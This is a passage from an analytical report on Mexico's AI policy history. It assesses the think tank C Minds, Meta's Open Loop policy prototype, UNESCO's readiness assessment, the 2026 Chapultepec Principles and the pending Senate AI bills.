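Del Pozo "coordinated a sandbox" for more transparent and explainable AI in Mexico, according to her Wilson Center biography, *Claudia del Pozo*. That project and a later one in Uruguay, which the biography also calls a sandbox, were both policy prototypes.

In a sandbox, the regulator often relaxes some rules for the companies that take part. For example, it might let a company offer a product to a limited number of customers while the regulator watches for harm. A policy prototype tests a draft rule instead. Companies follow the draft, which has no legal force, and all existing laws still apply to them.

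Open Loop Mexico belongs to the second kind. INAI supported the project, but nothing suggests that it admitted companies, supervised their products or exempted them from any duty. Meta's programme also distinguishes between the terms. In April 2023 it published a separate report on the regulatory sandboxes planned under the EU's AI Act.

People in technology policy often use "sandbox" loosely for any controlled experiment, so the biography may not have been meant to inflate the project. But Mexico had no public scheme for supervising AI companies in 2021, and a reader could easily conclude from the biography that it did. People linked to the congressional alliance ANIA later suggested a sandbox that, by contrast, would have needed a public authority to run it.

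### Meta's part in the test

Meta was helping to write model rules on explaining automated decisions. It had an interest in the outcome because such rules could apply to how it ranks posts and chooses advertisements. The ten companies that judged whether the draft was practical would also have had to obey a binding version. Open Loop names no consumer group among the partners, so it is unclear who represented the people receiving the explanations.

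A company in this position can influence the result without falsifying anything. It can choose a topic on which it is comfortable with regulation, and ask whether a rule is workable for business more often than whether it protects anyone. Companies are better placed to report that an instruction is confusing or expensive than to say whether a customer who was wrongly refused a loan could use the explanation to challenge the decision.

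The case for Open Loop is that legislators often write technology rules without knowing how companies would carry them out. Gomes de Andrade (2022), reporting on the programme's test in Asia and the Pacific, presents it as a joint effort by regulators, governments, businesses, academics and civil society that improves rules before they are enacted. This argument has some merit, because a rule that ten willing companies cannot understand will probably fail with thousands of unwilling ones. In Mexico, the project's partners also included the IDB and INAI, whose interests differed from Meta's. Del Pozo, who led the project for C Minds, told Gozain that suitable legal frameworks were "crucial", partly because companies did not make ethics a priority, so she was not arguing for self-regulation.

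C Minds was small, though, and Meta had become an important partner. The Eon lab's page lists three current projects, two of them with Meta. One was the Uruguayan prototype, on technologies that protect privacy when companies use personal data. The other was a report on Latin American views of the metaverse, the virtual worlds that Meta was then promoting heavily. Del Pozo said in the interview that companies that had hired C Minds once often came back to design another project. This was a reasonable way to keep a think tank going, but it also gave C Minds a reason to avoid conclusions that would put off a returning partner.

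No evidence suggests that Meta changed a finding. The test can support modest claims about whether businesses understood the draft and could apply it. It is much weaker evidence that the draft would have protected the public, and ten volunteers are too few to represent Mexican companies.

### What regulators did with the results

Open Loop had run a similar test in Singapore, and the comparison helps explain why the Mexican one led to so little. Its partners there were the government's media development authority and data protection commission. Twelve companies from the region tested a prototype based on the government's AI governance framework and self-assessment guide, according to Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability through Policy Prototyping*. Anything the companies found confusing could go directly to the officials responsible for those documents.

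In Mexico, the partners were developing a new framework and had no equivalent government text to improve. The federal AI principles of 2018 applied only to public bodies, and the country had no AI law that could have included the recommendations.

INAI was the most likely user of the playbook. It oversaw how companies handled personal data and could have turned the playbook into guidance for them without waiting for Congress. There is no sign that it did, and it no longer can, because Congress has abolished it. *Transparencia Algorítmica y Derecho de Acceso a la Información en México* (Valadez Bautista, 2026), a February 2026 presentation on algorithmic transparency, covers the effects of INAI's disappearance.

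The Open Loop recommendations may have influenced the rules that Jalisco issued in July 2024 on AI in its own administration, which gLOCAL Evaluation Week (2026) excerpts. The rules require AI systems to be "transparent and/or explainable" in how they work and make decisions. Agencies must disclose a system's limitations without exaggerating its abilities, and explain the system in terms that users can understand. This wording is close to that of the Open Loop report, which had come out less than a year earlier, and C Minds had worked with the state through fAIr LAC.

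But the rules bind public bodies, while the prototype was for companies, and nothing connects the two documents directly. Transparency and explainability were standard principles by 2024, and the OECD's AI principles included both, so Jalisco's officials could have written the same passage without knowing about Open Loop.

The approach spread to Uruguay, where the national data protection and electronic government authorities joined C Minds and Meta in a project. C Minds called it the world's first policy prototype of its kind, although Open Loop launched a matching project in Brazil at the same time. The Uruguayan project gave C Minds more work and a better way to reach regulators, but it did not affect Mexican rules.

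### Appointments at UNESCO and other bodies

Gómez Mont's most prominent international role was her seat in UNESCO's drafting group on AI ethics, for which the source is her World Economic Forum profile. Government representatives negotiated over the experts' draft, and UNESCO's member states adopted the resulting recommendation at their general conference in November 2021. The profile describes it as "signed by 193 countries", but it was adopted rather than signed and doesn't bind them as a treaty would. She had a part in an important text, but particular provisions can't be traced to her, let alone to C Minds.

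Gómez Mont also sits on the steering committee of Women4Ethical AI, a UNESCO network of women working in the field. ITIF confirms this role and adds that she chaired a World Economic Forum council on "AI for Humanity". Outside the UN system, she helped found the Latin American circle of the IEEE's initiative on ethical standards. These personal appointments probably helped C Minds find partners and gave her early knowledge of international debates, but they did not make C Minds a member of any of these bodies or authorize it to represent Mexico.

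Two other organisations, PIT Policy Lab and Centro-i, had closer institutional links than C Minds to UNESCO's work in Mexico. *Latin American women drive change in AI algorithms* reports that Martínez Pinto founded PIT Policy Lab in 2021. PIT collaborated on UNESCO's 2023 study of AI and Indigenous peoples in Latin America, and a news release carried by Publicnow (2023) calls it "an independent C Minds spin-out". C Minds can take some credit for having employed PIT's founder, but the work was PIT's. The expert team for UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial*, an assessment of how ready Mexico was for AI, came from Centro-i.

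The connection with the OECD was looser still. The OECD and C Minds were both allies of fAIr LAC, and the OECD's policy database includes documents that C Minds helped to write. The profiles of Gómez Mont and Del Pozo list other international roles but no position at the OECD.

The profiles also list no role at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and no other record of one has been found for C Minds staff. Mexico's nominees served in GPAI's four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. In August 2024 some of them wrote *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024) with members of a feminist AI research network. None of its nine authors comes from C Minds. Not all of Mexico's GPAI experts took part, so the author list alone cannot rule out a GPAI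 role for anyone at C Minds, but it is consistent with the profiles.

The paper also has different priorities from Open Loop Mexico. Ricaurte and colleagues want the groups most at risk of harm from AI to take part in decisions at every stage, and write that earlier initiatives had not considered many of these groups. Their proposals would require companies to explain harmful decisions and take responsibility for them. They call for systems that outsiders can audit and trace, stronger data protection law with penalties that deter companies, and compensation for people whom AI harms.

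## A narrower role for C Minds and a new federal AI policy, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the part of C Minds that had done most of its recent AI governance work became a separate think tank, the Eon Institute. C Minds still says it designs digital policy, but its most visible project since then uses AI for nature conservation. Federal interest in AI meanwhile revived, first in Congress and then under Claudia Sheinbaum, who became president in October 2024. Neither C Minds nor Eon has a documented role in the main federal texts of these years. In early December 2026 Mexico still had no general AI law or current national AI strategy.

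### The Eon Institute

Claudia del Pozo launched the institute in the summer of 2023. Her Wilson Center biography calls it an "independent spin-out" of the area she had directed at C Minds. That area was the Eon Resilience Lab, which had run Open Loop Mexico. She had worked at C Minds since 2016 and had managed the 2020 agenda for the IA2030Mx coalition. Martínez Pinto had founded PIT Policy Lab two years earlier, so the heads of both C Minds labs that worked on AI now had their own organisations.

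The split seems to have been friendly, since Del Pozo stayed on as a senior consultant to C Minds. It is unclear from her biography which staff, contracts or funds went with her, but she did take her experience with both the testing of draft rules and the national agenda. Eon, not C Minds, joined the Wilson Center's project on Mexican AI policy. Del Pozo also sits on a British advisory council on emerging technologies in Mexico, so Eon now has its own link to the British government, whose embassy commissioned the 2018 report.

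### Conservation work in Yucatán

C Minds' best-documented environmental project is Tech4Nature Mexico, which monitors jaguars and other wildlife on the Yucatán Peninsula. The Paris Peace Forum's *Tech4Nature Mexico* (2025), a project summary for that year's AI Action Summit, lists the partners as the state government, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), the Chinese technology company Huawei, the local university UPY and other local groups. Indigenous and youth communities lead the project jointly with these partners.

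The software learns from photographs and sound recordings. The photographs come from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. In such systems, people usually label a sample of the pictures by species, and the software learns from the sample to sort the rest. Jaguars suit this method because each has its own pattern of spots, so a program can in principle tell individuals apart and help biologists avoid counting the same animal twice. Acoustic sensors pick up animals that rarely pass a camera, such as birds and frogs. The software typically turns a recording into an image of its frequencies over time, then looks for the shapes of known calls. Both methods depend on good labelled examples, and a model trained in one forest may do worse in another.

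The project has produced tools for identifying jaguars and detecting species, according to a Paris Peace Forum summary that comes at least partly from C Minds. The summary also lists effects on conservation policy and community well-being, but does not name a policy or give an error rate or a count of animals. The tools are therefore the only fairly firm result so far.

C Minds also has a programme called AI for Climate, and Gómez Mont has run the biodiversity programme NaturaTech LAC since 2024. This work continues an earlier interest, as the British Council had named her a Climate Champion before she worked on AI strategy. C Minds also continued to pair a state government with a large technology company, in this case Yucatán with Huawei. Huawei's involvement raises fewer problems than Meta's did in Open Loop, because nobody in Yucatán was drafting rules that Huawei would have to follow.

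### ANIA and its agenda for the next government

Senator Alejandra Lagunes, who had headed the National Digital Strategy Coordination under Peña Nieto, brought AI policy back to federal politics. She led the Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA), which launched in the Senate on 21 April 2023. ANIA brought together legislators, officials, companies, academics and civil society to discuss AI and propose policy.

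In January 2024 Lagunes explained her plans in *Latin America joins global AI regulations race as threats grow*, an article on Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. She wanted a strategy that would take Mexicans "from consumers to developers" of AI, and warned that "regulating based on fear" could stop innovation. ANIA planned to give a policy paper to whoever won the presidential election that June. She said the paper would become part of the National Development Plan and prepare the way for regulation and a dedicated budget.

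ANIA hoped to avoid the fate of the 2018 strategy by giving its proposal to the new president at the start of a term, but the proposal still depended on the president wanting it.

The result was a proposed national AI agenda for 2024 to 2030, which the OECD's policy database lists as *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030*. The title is easy to confuse with that of the coalition's agenda, also a proposal, which the same database dates 2018 to 2030. The database describes ANIA's proposal as a joint effort by experts from many sectors and the general public, with UNESCO as a partner. The description does not mention C Minds or Eon, but it is too short to name most contributors. Del Pozo's biography says that her work has reached both chambers of Congress, so she may well have had some contact with ANIA.

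ANIA's working groups also called for an AI sandbox as a flexible way to deal with the technology's technical, legal and ethical problems. OECD's *Sandbox Regulatorio Mexico* records the proposal. A related OECD description says that ANIA began an analysis with the British Embassy and a Mexican organisation called AMCID to promote technical exchange between Britain and Mexico and update the picture of AI in Mexico. The embassy was thus supporting another study of Mexican AI policy about six years after the first, apparently with different local partners. Neither entry names C Minds or Eon or shows that a regulator opened a sandbox.

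### UNESCO's assessment of 2024

In June 2023, ANIA asked UNESCO to examine how ready Mexico was for the ethical use of AI, which led to UNESCO's *México Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024). More than 250 people and organisations contributed, many of them through 18 round tables. The acknowledgements name ANIA and the team from Centro-i, the think tank that applied UNESCO's method. They do not name C Minds or Eon, though either could have been among the contributors.

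UNESCO found that Mexico had no AI strategy and no adequate national digital strategy. The López Obrador government's National Digital Strategy for 2021 to 2024 mostly contained guidelines on austerity and on making good use of computers in the federal administration, and it did not cover AI. The federal budget had no line for AI, and spending on digital equipment fell from 0.69% of programmable spending in 2018 to 0.56% in 2023. On a Latin American index for 2023, Mexico scored 8.33 out of 100 for AI strategy, compared with a regional average of 35.41.

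The assessment also contains better evidence of Mexico's decline than the often-cited 46-place fall in the Government AI Readiness Index. In the 2017 edition, Mexico ranked ahead of 13 other OECD countries, including Chile, Poland and Portugal. By 2023 all 13 had overtaken it, so Mexico was probably last or close to last in the original group. The addition of new countries to the index cannot explain that drop, though changes in the indicators may explain part of it.

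UNESCO put its 24 main recommendations in order. It said Mexico should first map the organisations involved in AI and how they affect one another, then sort out the law, then choose institutions, and then issue a national strategy as part of the National Development Plan. The 2018 report had also begun with a map of the field, but UNESCO wanted one that traced the effects of policies as well as listing who was active. UNESCO also counted on two independent bodies, the IFT and the now-defunct INAI, to help govern AI.

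### The Chapultepec Principles

Sheinbaum's government gave responsibility for AI policy to the science ministry, the Secretaría de Ciencia, Humanidades, Tecnología e Innovación (Secihti), and a digital agency, the Agencia de Transformación Digital y Telecomunicaciones (ATDT). According to the OECD database, the ATDT's main job is to put government procedures online. The agency also aims to pool the government's technical capacity and reduce its dependence on outside technology.

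On 29 January 2026 the two bodies presented ten ethical principles at a forum in Mexico City's National Museum of Anthropology. Under Secihti and ATDT's *Principios de Chapultepec* (2026), AI should:

1. expand people's rights and never reduce them
2. leave a human answerable for every decision it supports
3. make no automated decision that nobody can explain
4. be governed collectively, with public participation
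5. improve everyone's well-being
6. undergo checks on its social and environmental effects before and during use
7. serve national needs and Mexico's technological autonomy
8. come with stronger education and research
9. reflect the country's cultures and Indigenous languages
10. treat data as a public good that needs protection

The launch announcement, Secihti and ATDT's *Presentan Declaración de ética y buenas prácticas para el uso y desarrollo* (2026), calls the principles a non-binding guide that public bodies, companies and social organisations may adopt. Rosaura Ruiz Gutiérrez, the science minister, called the declaration a "roadmap", which overstates it because it contains no actions, deadlines or funding. It is better read as a statement of what officials would like a later law to contain, and the forum aimed to gather material for legislation.

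The third principle is stricter than the Open Loop recommendations or Del Pozo's case-by-case approach to opaque systems. Read literally, it would rule out automated decisions by opaque systems, however accurate. On this point, at least, officials do not seem to have followed C Minds' work with Meta.

### The general AI law before the Senate

Congress has been considering several AI bills at once, and press reports do not always specify which one they cover. The most ambitious comes from a special Senate commission on AI. According to El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026), the commission published a working document in July 2025 that proposed a general law to regulate and promote AI.

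The draft sorts AI systems by risk. It would ban cognitive manipulation and social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour. High-risk systems would face tighter controls, and limited-risk systems would have to meet transparency requirements. Systems with minimal impact would follow only the rules that already apply to their field.

Before passing such a law, Congress would have to amend Articles 3 and 73 of the Constitution. The change to Article 73 would give Congress express power to legislate on AI and to divide responsibilities between the federation and the states. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber and the approval of most state legislatures. Congress would then have to bring 17 existing legal instruments into line.

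On 21 April 2026 the commission said it was ready to file a bill. Nine days later it said it was preparing one along with a national plan. The ordinary session ended that week without the bill reaching the floor. By then Congress had regulated particular uses of AI, including cloning artists' voices and images and using algorithms to manage work on digital platforms.

Senator Karina Isabel Ruiz Ruiz, of the governing party Morena, had filed a separate bill on 11 February. The *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* would create a regulatory agency under Secihti to classify systems by risk, investigate complaints and issue rules for the public and private sectors. The president would have to publish a national AI strategy within 180 days of the law taking effect. The drafting has gaps. For example, the bill penalises anyone who uses a high-risk system without authorisation but includes no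 procedure for obtaining it. By July the bill had gone to committee, and Congress had not approved it.

By September Congress was aiming to pass a general law before the end of the year. On 22 September specialists warned that Mexico still lacked a national vision of the role it wanted to play in AI and how to develop its own capabilities, according to EFE's report in ABC Color, *México avanza hacia una ley de IA entre alertas por falta de* (2026). UNESCO had put the legal framework before the strategy, so Congress was not necessarily wrong to start with a law. A law can assign responsibility for a strategy and perhaps make the strategy harder for the next president to drop. But somebody would still have to write the strategy and decide which research to fund and which public services to improve, and the specialists had reason to worry that nobody was making those decisions.

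Two days later Sheinbaum called for a debate among experts and citizens and opposed banning the technology, according to Uribe (2026) in *Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo*. In *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?*, a newspaper column of 18 November, López-Portillo (2026) argued that a rushed law could do as much harm as having no rules. López-Portillo favoured an independent regulator with its own resources and academic support, whereas the agency in Ruiz Ruiz's bill would answer to a ministry.

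By November, the Senate was reviewing some version of an AI bill. The Academia Mexicana de la Comunicación had made 58 proposals on it, according to Quadratín Querétaro's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA* (2026). The academy had also discussed another bill that the deputies Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez were preparing. It is unclear whether the Senate text was the commission's bill, Ruiz Ruiz's or a third bill.

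The senators had not agreed on a model either. On 30 November Senator Yeidckol Polevnsky said the Senate was still comparing foreign laws, according to El Economista's *Regulación de IA está en la agenda del Senado* (2026). She thought Europe's law held back innovation and Mexico could draw on China's. Polevnsky chairs the committee on relations with Asia and the Pacific and was speaking at a Huawei event, so her view may not be typical. It also fits poorly with the commission's draft, whose risk categories look much like the European ones.

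Sheinbaum then made a law in 2026 very unlikely. On 3 December she called regulation "indispensable" but said that forums with specialists and legislators would begin the following year (Gutierrez, *Sheinbaum considera indispensable regular la inteligencia artificial en México*, 2026). The regional newspaper Periódico Zócalo treated this as a delay (*Aplaza Sheinbaum a 2027 foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México*, 2026). Morena and its allies control Congress and have little reason to pass a general law weeks before the president opens a consultation on it.

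### The 2018 recommendations in 2026

The table compares the 2018 report's main proposals on institutions, data, ethics and law with the situation in early December 2026. It leaves out research and education. The Chapultepec Principles support both, but they do not create the national research centre or the school and university courses that the report proposed.

| 2018 recommendation | Position in December 2026 | Who acted | Credit to C Minds, the 2018 report or the 2020 agenda |
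|---|---|---|---|
| AI steering group and Office for AI | Partly done: two bodies share AI policy, without a dedicated AI office | Secihti and ATDT | None in the Chapultepec Principles |
| A lasting national strategy | Not done: the 2018 strategy lapsed | ANIA and UNESCO called for a new one; Ruiz Ruiz's bill would require it | UNESCO credits C Minds and mentions the agenda; Ruiz Ruiz credits none of them |
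| AI ethics council, guidelines and quality marks | Partly done: principles only | Secihti and ATDT | None in the Chapultepec Principles |
| Review of data protection rules by INAI | Partly done: guidance on AI and personal data in 2022, before INAI's abolition | INAI | None known |
| Reform of intellectual property law | Partly done: rules on cloning artists' voices and images | Congress | None known |
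| Data sandbox for sharing data | Not done: ANIA proposed a regulatory sandbox, which is a different scheme | ANIA and the British Embassy | None in the OECD's entries |

Only UNESCO gives C Minds explicit credit. In its history of Mexican AI policy, UNESCO says that the government's 2018 initiative led to the report's recommendations, and it names C Minds and Oxford Insights as collaborators in a footnote. It also describes the coalition's agenda as the product of more than 400 people, far fewer than the 1,500 survey respondents Martínez Pinto reported, so the figure may exclude people who only answered the survey. UNESCO based this history on a 2020 article about the strategy, apparently the one Gómez Mont wrote with Zapata. The credit therefore shows that their account reached an official audience but does not independently confirm it.

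The Chapultepec Principles cite no earlier Mexican document, not even the 14 AI principles that the federal government issued in November 2018. Officials almost certainly knew about the earlier work, because slides on Secihti's website had described both the 2018 strategy and the 2020 agenda a year before. Short declarations often have no references, so the omission does not prove that nobody consulted the earlier documents.

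Ruiz Ruiz's bill is more informative because it has footnotes. It reviews the AI strategies of Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain without mentioning that Mexico once had one. It cites neither the 2018 report nor the 2020 agenda, and it does not name C Minds. It makes three citations to a study of AI in Mexico whose subtitle refers to a national strategy and the importance of a sandbox. Judging by the title, this is probably the study that ANIA began with the British Embassy. It is unclear whether anyone from C Minds or Eon contributed to the study.
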